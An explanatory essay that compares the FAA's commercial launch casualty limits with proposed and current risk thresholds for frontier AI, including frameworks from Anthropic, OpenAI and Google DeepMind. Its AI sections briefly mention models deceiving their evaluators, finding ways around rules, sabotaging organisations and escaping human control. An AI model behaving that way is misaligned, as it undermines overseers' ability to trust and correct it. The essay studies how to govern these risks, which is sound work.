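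Any launch of an ordinary single-use rocket that met the three old limits would also meet the new one, because three hazards of at most 30 in a million each add up to no more than 90. A vehicle could pass the old rules and fail the new one only where the old rules ignored a hazard. For spacecraft returning from orbit, the old rules limited only the risk from debris, to 30 in a million for launch and re-entry combined. Suppose a capsule's debris risk is 10 in a million at launch and 15 at re-entry, and its propellant could add another 150 at re-entry if it spilled on landing. The capsule would have met the old limit but would fail the new one, because its re-entry risk totals 165 in a million. Blue Origin, a rocket company, opposed counting toxic release at re-entry because most propellant is gone by then. The FAA replied that it knew of plans to land spacecraft with a large toxic load still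 on board.

A single total lets an operator accept more of one hazard in return for less of another. For example, debris might add 20 in a million to a launch's expected casualties at any hour. By day, when many people are outdoors, toxic release adds 40 and blast adds 10. At night, when most people are indoors, toxic release adds 10 and blast adds 35. The old rule forbids the day launch because of toxic release and the night launch because of blast. The new rule permits both, and the night launch has the lower total, 65 compared with 70.

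The drawback of a single limit is that one hazard can account for all the permitted risk. An operator could lower the risk from gas and blast near the launch pad but expose people under the flight path to more debris.

### A common unit for injuries

The FAA overcame its earlier objection to adding the three hazards together by counting injuries according to their severity. It uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which emergency staff grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (not survivable). Anyone with an injury of level 3 ("serious") or above counts as one casualty, whatever the cause. A person who recovers from a serious injury counts the same as a person who dies, so the FAA's limits are stricter than numerically equal limits on deaths, such as those in Britain and the Netherlands.

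The FAA advised operators to replace the contradictory assumptions with realistic ones. It also argued that adding cautious estimates together would cause little error, because conditions that make one hazard worse usually make another less important. For example, when SpaceX launched a mission to the International Space Station in 2012, the estimated casualties from debris were 98 to 121 in a million. Toxic release added less than 10 in a million, and blast added almost nothing.

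### The dispute over rounding

The FAA rounds the total to one significant digit before comparing it with the limit, so 149 in a million rounds to 100 and passes, while 151 rounds to 200 and fails. In practice, the highest total a launch could have without a waiver rose by about two-thirds, from 90 to 149 in a million.

None of the nine commenters on the proposal objected to adding the three hazards together. But ACTA, a company that had built software for estimating launch risk, objected to the rounding. It said the difference between 100 and 149 was "real and significant", and that commercial launches would in effect get a limit 50% higher than the one the Air Force and NASA used.

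The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for a second significant digit to be meaningful. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet valid methods put its chance of failing on a particular mission at under 2% to over 4%. For a new rocket with two successful flights, one standard method gives a 28% chance of failure, and there is about a one in five chance that the true figure is at least twice as high.

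This shows that the estimates are rough, but not that a regulator should round them in the operator's favour. If a launch has a calculated total of 149 in a million, the true figure might be 300. ACTA suggested a limit of 90 in a million, which would have let totals of up to 95 pass. The FAA refused because it thought this implied too much precision, although 90 in a million also has only one significant digit. Rounding to one significant digit works in steps of 10 below 100 in a million and in steps of 100 above it, so the FAA's choice of limit made the rounding unusually generous.

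### Why the FAA chose 1 in 10,000

The FAA took the new figure from the Air Force and NASA, which had both moved in 2010 to a total of 100 in a million. It also wanted to reduce the need for waivers, since by 2014 every commercial mission to the space station had needed one from the old collective limits. The FAA expected the new rule to avoid 38 waivers in ten years, saving the industry and the government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million.

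In its 2014 proposal, the FAA said government launches had given it the historical data it previously lacked. The Air Force had conducted more than 5,000 launches under the old limit, and more than 100 American launches and re-entries had exceeded 100 in a million without hurting anyone on the ground.

A record without casualties is weak evidence about risks this small. If all 5,000 Air Force launches had been exactly at the debris limit, the expected number of debris casualties would have been 0.15. If the risk had been ten times higher, the chance of no casualties would still have been more than one in five. ACTA made a similar point about the missions flown under waivers. The FAA answered that it was not relying on a small number of successful launches. By law, it may regulate only as far as necessary to protect the public, and the Air Force and NASA had found no reason for a stricter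 limit.

Other commenters wanted a looser limit. Blue Origin asked for 1 in 1,000 because government ranges had granted waivers up to that level for some re-entries. The FAA refused, arguing that a general limit should be stricter than the risk a regulator might tolerate in unusual circumstances.

### What each limit catches

The current rules, known as Part 450, have been in force since March 2021, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). They keep the collective limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. They also limit the chance that a launch injures any one member of the public to 1 in a million, according to eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*. Staff at neighbouring facilities have looser limits, 2 in 10,000 collectively and 1 in 100,000 individually.

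The individual limit is older than the 2016 change, but for single-use rockets it used to apply "for each hazard" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). It now applies to the three hazards together. Someone who faces a risk of 0.8 in a million from each hazard, or 2.4 in a million in total, would have been within the old limit but is over the new one.

Suppose five people live in a farmhouse near the launch pad, and each has a 10 in a million chance of injury. The expected casualties total 50 in a million, half the collective limit, but each person's risk is ten times the individual limit. Now suppose a rocket flies over 500,000 people who each face a risk of 1 in a billion. Each person's risk is far below the individual limit, but the expected casualties total 500 in a million, five times the collective limit.

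Operators find the individual limit easier to meet. By 2014, the FAA had never waived it and had refused the only request, because an operator can almost always reduce the risk to one person by reasonable means. For example, an operator can move five people out of a farmhouse more easily than it can move a flight path away from half a million people.

Neither limit distinguishes a likely small accident from an unlikely disaster. Part 450 therefore also requires protection against what it calls high consequence events. An operator can use a system that ends the flight of a stray rocket, demonstrate that the rocket is reliable enough, or show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing over a city, where a failure would cause 0.05 casualties on average. The launch has 50 in a million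 expected casualties and passes the collective limit, but the failure would cause 50 times as many expected casualties as the third option allows.

This test still uses an average, so it treats a 1 in 20 chance of one casualty the same as a 1 in 2,000 chance of 100. An F-N curve would distinguish the two. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), an advisory standard for US military test ranges, has separate criteria for catastrophic risk.

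In November 2026, the FAA proposed three changes to how operators show this protection, with comments due by 9 December. One concerns a limit of 0.01 expected casualties for a failure that sends a rocket off course. Some applicants have calculated separate figures for flights that the operator ends and flights that continue off course. The FAA wants a single average for each type of failure. For example, the operator might end nine in ten of the flights with a given failure, with 0.002 expected casualties each, while the tenth continues, with 0.05. If the average is weighted by likelihood, it is 0.0068, which passes, even though the figure for flights that continue is five times the limit.

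### No limit on a year's total

Each of these limits applies to a single event, so the total risk depends on what the FAA counts as an event and how many events there are.

The FAA once refused to set separate limits for launch and re-entry, because two limits of 30 in a million would have let a mission reach 60 in a million. In 2010, it waived the combined limit for a SpaceX mission with a total of 47 in a million, because launch and re-entry were each below 30. The 2016 rule gave each its own limit of 100 in a million. The FAA reasoned that the operator checks the spacecraft in orbit before deciding whether to bring it down, and that launch and re-entry usually endanger different people. ACTA objected that a spacecraft that fails this check may eventually fall uncontrolled, a risk that neither limit covers. The FAA agreed, but said the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries. Suborbital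 flights still have one limit from launch to landing, because nothing separates the two phases and the vehicle is certain to come down.

The number of licensed launches and re-entries is growing quickly, from 14 in fiscal year 2015 to 148 in 2024, according to the FAA. The White House wants the country to support more than 1,000 a year by 2030, according to Via Satellite's *White House Targets Support for 1,000 Launches Per Year by 2030* (2026), and the US Department of Transportation expects 10,000 licensed operations a year by 2035. The table shows the expected casualties if every operation were at the current limit of 1 in 10,000.

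| Launches and re-entries a year | Expected casualties a year |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0014 |
| 148 | 0.0148 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

The invented chemical site's 0.006 expected deaths a year equal the expected casualties from 60 launches at the limit, though the launch figure also counts serious injuries. The individual limit has the same weakness. If a site launched 100 rockets a year and the same neighbour was at the limit each time, that person's yearly risk of injury would be 1 in 10,000. HSE's maximum yearly risk of death for a plant's neighbours is also 1 in 10,000, and the Dutch limit for houses is a hundred times lower.

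The safety criteria in § 450.101 set no yearly limit. In 2016, the FAA said it would review the collective limit periodically, taking the number of launches into account, but this does not oblige it to tighten the limit as launches increase. A yearly limit would be harder to administer, because the FAA would have to divide it among competing companies and decide what to do if one company's launches used it up. HSE had faced a similar problem when it dropped its limit for the whole British reactor programme.

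## Proposals to set risk limits for AI developers

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. They could define it by what a model can do, rather than by how likely it is to harm people. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argued for limits on the harm itself. They use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose systems. They found only passing academic discussion of such limits for AI, so they reviewed those used in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the transport of hazardous materials.

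Koessler and colleagues contrast two ways of deciding when a model is too dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Their example limits how many percentage points a system may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage, but they don't give a figure for either the increase or the damage.

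The same ability in an AI model can carry very different risks, depending on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can access the model, and how well society is prepared. In 2024, AI companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was.

If a company measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, it can also direct its safety work to where it prevents the most harm. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would make this possible even without a limit. A limit commits the company to a level of acceptable risk before it sees the results, so it cannot decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. A limit also leaves the company free to choose its safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly. But regulators then need enough expertise to check the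 company's estimates.

### What a limit has to specify

Koessler and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, a risk limit covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, because those scenarios make up a smaller part of the total risk. They cite the FAA's change from three limits on launch risk to one as an example.

Suppose society would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 or more people. Biological, chemical and cyber attacks cannot each be allowed the full 1 in 10,000. An equal split would allow each type about 1 in 30,000. The rule requires separate limits to be stricter than the total limit but does not specify how to divide the total. Equal shares can be too strict, as equal tenths were at the hypothetical chemical site. Separate limits also omit any type of hazard that nobody has listed, while a limit on the total covers it in principle.

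A risk limit must also specify the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, which fits companies' business cycle, but they point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, in which case the limit would not cover it. Analysts of chemical sites avoid this problem by counting an accident in the year it happens, even if the faulty tank is 30 years old. A limit for AI could likewise cover the harm expected in a given year from every model a company has ever released, so older models would use up part of the allowance for new ones.

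A risk limit also has to specify the area it covers. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a power station and to the population within 50 miles. AI companies sell their services worldwide, and a cyberattack can hit almost any connected computer, so Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world.

A risk limit also needs a rule for which harms count as caused by a model. A model should count as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, but that test alone would include a vast number of remote effects. One option is to count only direct harms, which would include harm to users and harm by criminals who use the model, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

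### The choice of baseline

People already commit cybercrime without AI, so Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. They want this increase expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether the baseline should include existing AI systems. If it also included the models that competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

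If the baseline for a risk limit includes the models already available, the total risk can keep growing even if every new model complies. Suppose the chance of a particular attack is 10 in a million a year without AI, and each new model may add up to 2 in a million. Ten models that each add 2 in a million would together triple the chance of an attack to 30 in a million. If the limit instead applied to the risk that all models together add to a world without AI, the second model would breach it.

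A marginal limit for AI allows each model to increase risk slightly, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a "boiling frog" problem. Developers compare their models with different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models, so nobody can simply add up the increases they report. European transport regulation also compares new systems with old ones, but requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

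The problem is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot withdraw them after release as it can a model that runs only on its own computers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) therefore rejects using a developer's previous open release as a baseline for the next one.

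### Numbers borrowed from other industries

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators choose acceptable levels of risk in three main ways. They look at the risks people already take, weigh costs against benefits, or copy limits from other industries, as most seem to have done. Many set the same limit for individuals, a 1 in a million risk of death per year, but their limits for large accidents vary enormously.

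Koessler and colleagues quote a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and others for Sandia National Laboratories. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, it gives the British limits for transporting dangerous substances as 1 in 10,000 a year for unacceptable risk and 1 in a million for acceptable risk. The limit for unacceptable risk matches the 1991 Canvey line, but the limit for acceptable risk differs from HSE's line for negligible risk, which is 1 in 10 million at 1,000 deaths. Using the survey's figure for AI would therefore set the lower limit ten times too high by HSE's standard.

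Industrial limits vary widely, even when the figures are correct. HSE's 2001 limit is ten times stricter than the 1991 line, and the survey's Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, 1 in a billion, is 100,000 times stricter. Anyone applying an industrial limit to AI would have to choose among these, and each reflects a judgement about a particular industry and its benefits.

Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI will need its own comparison of costs and benefits. They describe how shipping regulators made theirs by estimating how much benefit aviation produces per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would miss much of the benefit, such as fundamental scientific advances, and would include sales of products that do society little good.

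Koessler and colleagues show an F-N diagram and discuss the steep Dutch slope, but they don't propose an F-N limit line for AI.

### Informing decisions without making them

Koessler and colleagues mainly want companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for risk thresholds to decide releases on their own. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company can test for more reliably than it can estimate deaths.

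A risk threshold could also be used directly in a release decision. If the estimated risk exceeded the threshold, the company might have to run more tests with outside experts, or inform its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds more weight as risk estimates improve.

Some industrial risk limits inform a decision without settling it, such as ONR's figures for nuclear accidents and the Dutch orientation value for group risk, but in both cases a public authority makes the judgement. Under the weakest version of the AI proposal, the company could set the threshold aside because it doubted the estimate. Every estimate will be doubtful for some time, so this would remove much of the commitment that a limit is meant to create. Requiring the company to notify a regulator with a veto would preserve more of that commitment.

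### What later proposals would limit

Researchers have since proposed several other forms of limit.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Unit | Separate limits or one total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Risk from a company's decision to develop or release a model | Likelihood and severity of harm, such as deaths or economic damage | Either, but separate limits must be stricter |
| Campos and colleagues | Risk that society accepts from AI systems | Probability times severity per year, or the probability of a described scenario | A total in principle, but hazard types may have their own limits |
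| Caputo and colleagues | Expected harm from each AI system | Chance of a stated harm, or a scenario where numbers are impossible | Each system, with no fixed total for the industry |
| Raman and colleagues | Dangerous abilities and outcomes | Mostly descriptions in words | Separate limits for eight categories |
| Touzet and colleagues | Risk from each system, plus the worst outcomes | Probability and severity, plus proof that the worst cannot happen | Left to policymakers |

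In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, propose giving the limit more force than Koessler and colleagues do. They start from a "risk tolerance", such as a maximum yearly chance of a certain amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, the tolerance can limit the probability of a scenario instead. Their example is at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

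They then turn the tolerance into two things a company can measure: a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking tasks, and a sign of control, such as how often its safeguards stop misuse. For a given tolerance, a higher score requires better safeguards. Experts could help choose the tasks by judging which ones a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. If the safeguards fall short, the company must stop development until they improve.

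The tolerance is less clearly defined. Multiplying probability by severity, which is like calculating expected fatalities, gives the same result for a 10% chance of $100 million in damage as for a 1% chance of $1 billion. A limit on the chance of $1 billion in damage is like a single point on an F-N graph, and it allows any number of $100 million attacks. A regulator would have to choose between limiting the product and limiting the chance, or use both.

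Campos and colleagues also suggest that limits could be set in money for cyber risks and in casualties for biological risks. This is practical, but nobody can add the two risks together without assigning a monetary value to a death. Without that value, their "aggregate" tolerance would be a list of separate limits, and a company could reach every limit at once.

The total risk also depends on the number of companies. If ten companies each had a 10% chance a year of enabling an attack on infrastructure, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 65% a year. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the level of risk society accepts from AI systems in general. But they want each developer to state its own tolerance until regulators act, and nothing would keep the total within the level society accepts.

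Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) observe in *Risk Tiers* that research on AI risk management often concentrates on single companies, although society bears the risk from all of them. They want common methods that would let governments see the total risk and each company's share of it. Their memo followed a meeting of experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

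The memo proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Like any test applied to one item at a time, these tiers do not limit combined risk. Five systems with independent 1% chances of serious harm would each be acceptable, but the chance that at least one causes it is 4.9%, almost the unacceptable level.

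Caputo and colleagues would use numbers where possible. They think cybersecurity is a good place to start because organisations already report attacks and because AI will probably cause minor damage before major damage. Where numbers are impossible, they would describe a harmful scenario and put its full occurrence in the top tier and partial versions in lower tiers. If that also fails, they would use capability thresholds.

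A company could move a system to a lower tier by buying the safeguards that reduce risk most cheaply out of a "risk budget". Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. The memo suggests that this may be better while knowledge of safeguards is poor, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk. It also warns that if attackers can remove the safeguards, an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier no matter how much the company spends.

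Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, cover the widest range of harm. Their eight categories are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Most of their limits are qualitative. A model exceeds the weapons limit if it is substantially more useful than sources such as the internet and technical manuals for planning or carrying out an attack. It exceeds the deception limit if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety.

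These limits are closer to capability thresholds than to the industrial limits on deaths. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the limits should ideally include probabilities, and they offer templates with the percentages left blank. In the meantime, they prefer "good, not perfect" limits, set low enough to leave a margin for error. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a limit halfway to the ability of a human expert. They would also ignore some safeguards when judging whether a model exceeds the limit, because users can often bypass them.

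They repeat the rule that limits covering fewer kinds of harm should be stricter, but the rule can't be applied to their own limits, because there is no way to determine how much stricter "substantially more useful" should be when seven other categories also have limits.

### Zero risk and a ceiling on extinction

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that some AI harms would be so severe that their probability must be zero. For these harms, they want proof of safety as well as probability estimates.

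They base this on nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, all of which combine probabilities with pass-or-fail tests. Nuclear engineers assume a severe accident, such as a burst cooling pipe, add the worst single failure of a safety system, and show that the reactor stays within fixed limits. An aircraft must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes further and does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certification.

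Touzet and colleagues explain that AI developers cannot yet offer similar proof. Engineers design a reactor from known physical principles, but developers train a model on data, understand little of its internal workings, and cannot list every accident it might cause. Some models find ways around rules, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to study it. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

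Their industrial examples support strict tests better than they support requiring a probability of zero. A reactor that can survive a burst pipe and one further failure may not survive a burst pipe and two further failures, which is one reason nuclear regulators also limit the frequency of accidents. A strict test for AI might require that no single failed safeguard could let a user get help with a biological weapon. Such a test would be valuable, though it could not rule out every way a disaster might happen.

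Others would accept a very small risk instead of requiring zero. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has called for a numerical ceiling on the risk of human extinction. Such a ceiling would limit the F-N curve at only one point, about 8 billion deaths, so it would not limit the risk of an attack that killed a million people. It would also have to be extremely low to resemble industrial limits. A ceiling of 1 in 100 million a year would still allow 80 expected deaths a year from extinction, compared with 0.006 at the invented chemical site.

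### Are the proposed limits too weak?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies are replacing established safety practices with weaker ones. The paper is mainly about military uses and critical infrastructure, and it criticises companies for using a supposed arms race with China to justify rapid adoption.

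They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed numbers despite a real arms race. His upper limit for nuclear power was a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as HSE's later maximum for the public. The passage they quote gives his stricter design target inconsistently, as both 1 in 100 million and 0.1 deaths a year per million people (1 in 10 million). Either figure is far more definite than a company's assurance that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe".

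They also object to judging a model by its general abilities. Engineers show that a system is safe for a particular use, and aviation authorities approve individual aircraft designs. Engineers also grade the reliability of safety equipment, and the strictest grade allows at most one failure for every 10,000 times the equipment is needed. A high score on a set of puzzles does not show that a model could meet such a standard when selecting military targets.

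This objection is strong for a model built into a weapon or a power station, and existing limits for those systems should apply. It is less decisive for misuse, because someone who uses a public chatbot to plan a biological attack is not using it for a purpose the developer could have specified and certified. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that misuse of technology is not new and is separate from the safety of a system. But both misuse and system failures can kill people, and a limit on deaths from all causes would cover both. Their demand for numerical limits set in advance is also close to what Koessler and colleagues want, although Khlaaf and Myers West would not let companies choose the numbers.

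Another objection is that AI resembles electricity, and nobody holds power companies responsible for everything people do with electricity. Koessler and colleagues answer that the law already distinguishes causing harm from being responsible for it. They think limits on developers are most justified where a single event could do enormous damage and the developer supplies users directly.

### Rewarding low estimates

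A limit gives a company a reason to underestimate its risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, that companies use outside assessors, or that different people assess different stages of an attack. For a biological weapon, separate assessors could judge the idea, acquisition of materials, production of larger quantities, preparation and release. None of them would know how much their answer affected the final result.

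Dividing the work does not remove a bias that all the assessors share. If each of the five underestimates the probability of their stage by 20%, multiplying their estimates gives about a third of the true overall probability.

Another approach counts uncertainty against the company. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers measuring how much a model helps an attacker could compare either the average result or the upper end of the range with the limit. Suppose the limit on the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a company's best estimate is 1 in 20,000 but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 1 in 2,000. The company would meet the limit on its best estimate but not on the upper one. To pass the stricter test, it would need better evidence or better safeguards. By contrast, the FAA rounded uncertain launch risks in the operator's favour.

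Caputo and colleagues propose a similar safety buffer, which would be larger where measurements are less reliable and where the potential harm is greater. A company could still bias the range itself, so someone outside the company would have to check it.

### Whether ALARP could work for AI

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could use two limits, as HSE does, and apply ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") between them. This would stop a company from treating the upper limit as a target. They note that critics of ALARP say it is vague, leads to excessive caution and reduces innovation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that cost-benefit analysis is unsuited to deep uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify.

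ALARP depends on knowing roughly how much harm a safeguard prevents. Caputo and colleagues imagine a safeguard that costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to extract dangerous help from a model. Suppose this prevents a tenth of the deaths from misuse. If misuse would otherwise cause ten expected deaths a year, the safeguard costs $500,000 for each death it prevents in its first year, and a company should clearly buy it. If misuse would cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, the cost is $500 million per death, and the company could plausibly call that grossly disproportionate. An estimate of expected deaths that is uncertain by a factor of a thousand therefore does not establish whether ALARP requires the safeguard.

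The most effective precaution may also be to delay a model or never release it. At a chemical site, ALARP usually concerns equipment that costs a small part of what the site earns. An AI company could argue that the cost of a long delay is grossly disproportionate to almost any uncertain benefit. ALARP could therefore work for cheap safeguards with a clear effect, but decisions to release a dangerous model would still need an upper limit on risk that applies regardless of cost.

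### Who should set the limits

All these researchers think someone other than the companies should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. They think companies should set limits only until regulators do. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the limits through a democratic process, and companies to consult the public in the meantime. They also want companies to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

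Khlaaf and Myers West, who take the firmest position, follow Starr in thinking that in a democracy an expert's job ends with measuring the risk. On this view, even a strict limit is illegitimate if a company chose it. Koessler and colleagues would probably reply that companies already choose a level of risk whenever they release a model, and that publishing a limit at least lets other people object to it.

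AI experts are less united. Raman and colleagues cite a survey by Uuk and others in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set such limits. But almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a model breaches a limit.

Regulators would still need help from companies, which know what their models can do, and from intelligence agencies, which know more about potential attackers. Caputo and colleagues suggest sharing this information, but warn that close cooperation could give companies too much influence over their regulators.

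It is also unclear which public should decide. HSE sets limits for people in Britain, who share in the benefits of British industry. An AI model released in one country could help somebody attack another, whose citizens would have had no say in the limit even if the regulator counted their deaths equally. Raman and colleagues add that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

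## What AI developers and the law use now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, each publish a policy for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. All three policies rely mainly on capability thresholds. None limits the yearly chance that the company's models will kill a given number of people.

| Developer | Hazard types | Number of deaths | Probability | Are the hazards combined? |
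|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | None | None | In an overall assessment, without a limit |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | More than 50 in one incident | None published | No |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | None | None | No |

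### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, listed capability levels and the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and keeps capability thresholds but drops the unconditional promise to pause.

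Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. The third threshold covers misaligned AI systems, which have aims their developers did not intend, if they have enough access to sabotage an organisation and make a later catastrophe more likely. The last covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, including teams that develop AI.

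For each threshold, Anthropic describes what a developer should be able to show. For the lower weapons threshold, the developer should have a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly". It also gives no number of deaths, and the closest it comes is describing new weapons as ones that could do as much damage as COVID-19.

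Anthropic's precise figures concern the pace of research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI's help merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

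The four threats do not include cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi found this odd, though he understood the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. A list limited to catastrophes leaves out smaller, more frequent accidents, which can cause as many expected deaths. The tank fire at the invented chemical site is an example.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all the models it has released to the public and some that it uses internally. Including older models makes the report broader than a test of each new model would be. Anthropic's policy requires the company to assess the remaining risk from each of four threats and the overall risk, then explain whether the benefits justify these risks. But the policy gives no method for combining the risks from the four threats and sets no maximum for the overall risk.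 The chief executive and another senior employee make the final decision.

Unlike HSE, Anthropic has no upper line, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify any level of risk.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The severe harms it covers include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

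OpenAI (2026) still calls the company's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI therefore uses two very different values of N and gives no frequency for either.

OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for every category except manipulation, but the May framework contains neither the estimates nor a limit to compare them with. The framework instead sorts models into three tiers of capability. In the middle tier for weapons, a model meaningfully helps novices create a known biological or chemical threat. In the top tier, it helps an expert develop a dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process of making one without human intervention.

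Before releasing a model, OpenAI checks which tier the model has reached and whether the safeguards match that tier. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, the company adds safeguards or does not release the model. OpenAI makes a "holistic" judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out.

The company reviews the tiers for each category separately, so a model could be only just acceptable in all four. Nobody can add up the tiers to find the total risk they allow, the way the FAA could with its three old hazard limits.

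The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misaligned AI. Several of the levels describe models that would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This is the language of industrial risk analysis, but the framework gives no figure for either the expected harm or the scale. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

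### Risk ratings in words

When Anthropic (2026) introduced its Risk Reports, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings it has published are in words rather than numbers.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned AI "very low". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI to "low". It rated none of the four threats above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is.

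The August analysis of misaligned AI does have a mathematical form. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides this total into harm from known misalignment and harm from two kinds of unknown misalignment. Each part is a product:

probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

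Engineers calculate expected fatalities at a chemical site in much the same way. But Anthropic uses judgements such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" for the terms, and nobody can multiply these. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another takes it to mean 1 in 100,000, their totals differ by a factor of a hundred. Thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would add up the harm in practice.

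Based on its own arguments, Anthropic would have rated the risk "very low" again. It said it raised the rating because it was less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. This is a sensible precaution, but without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

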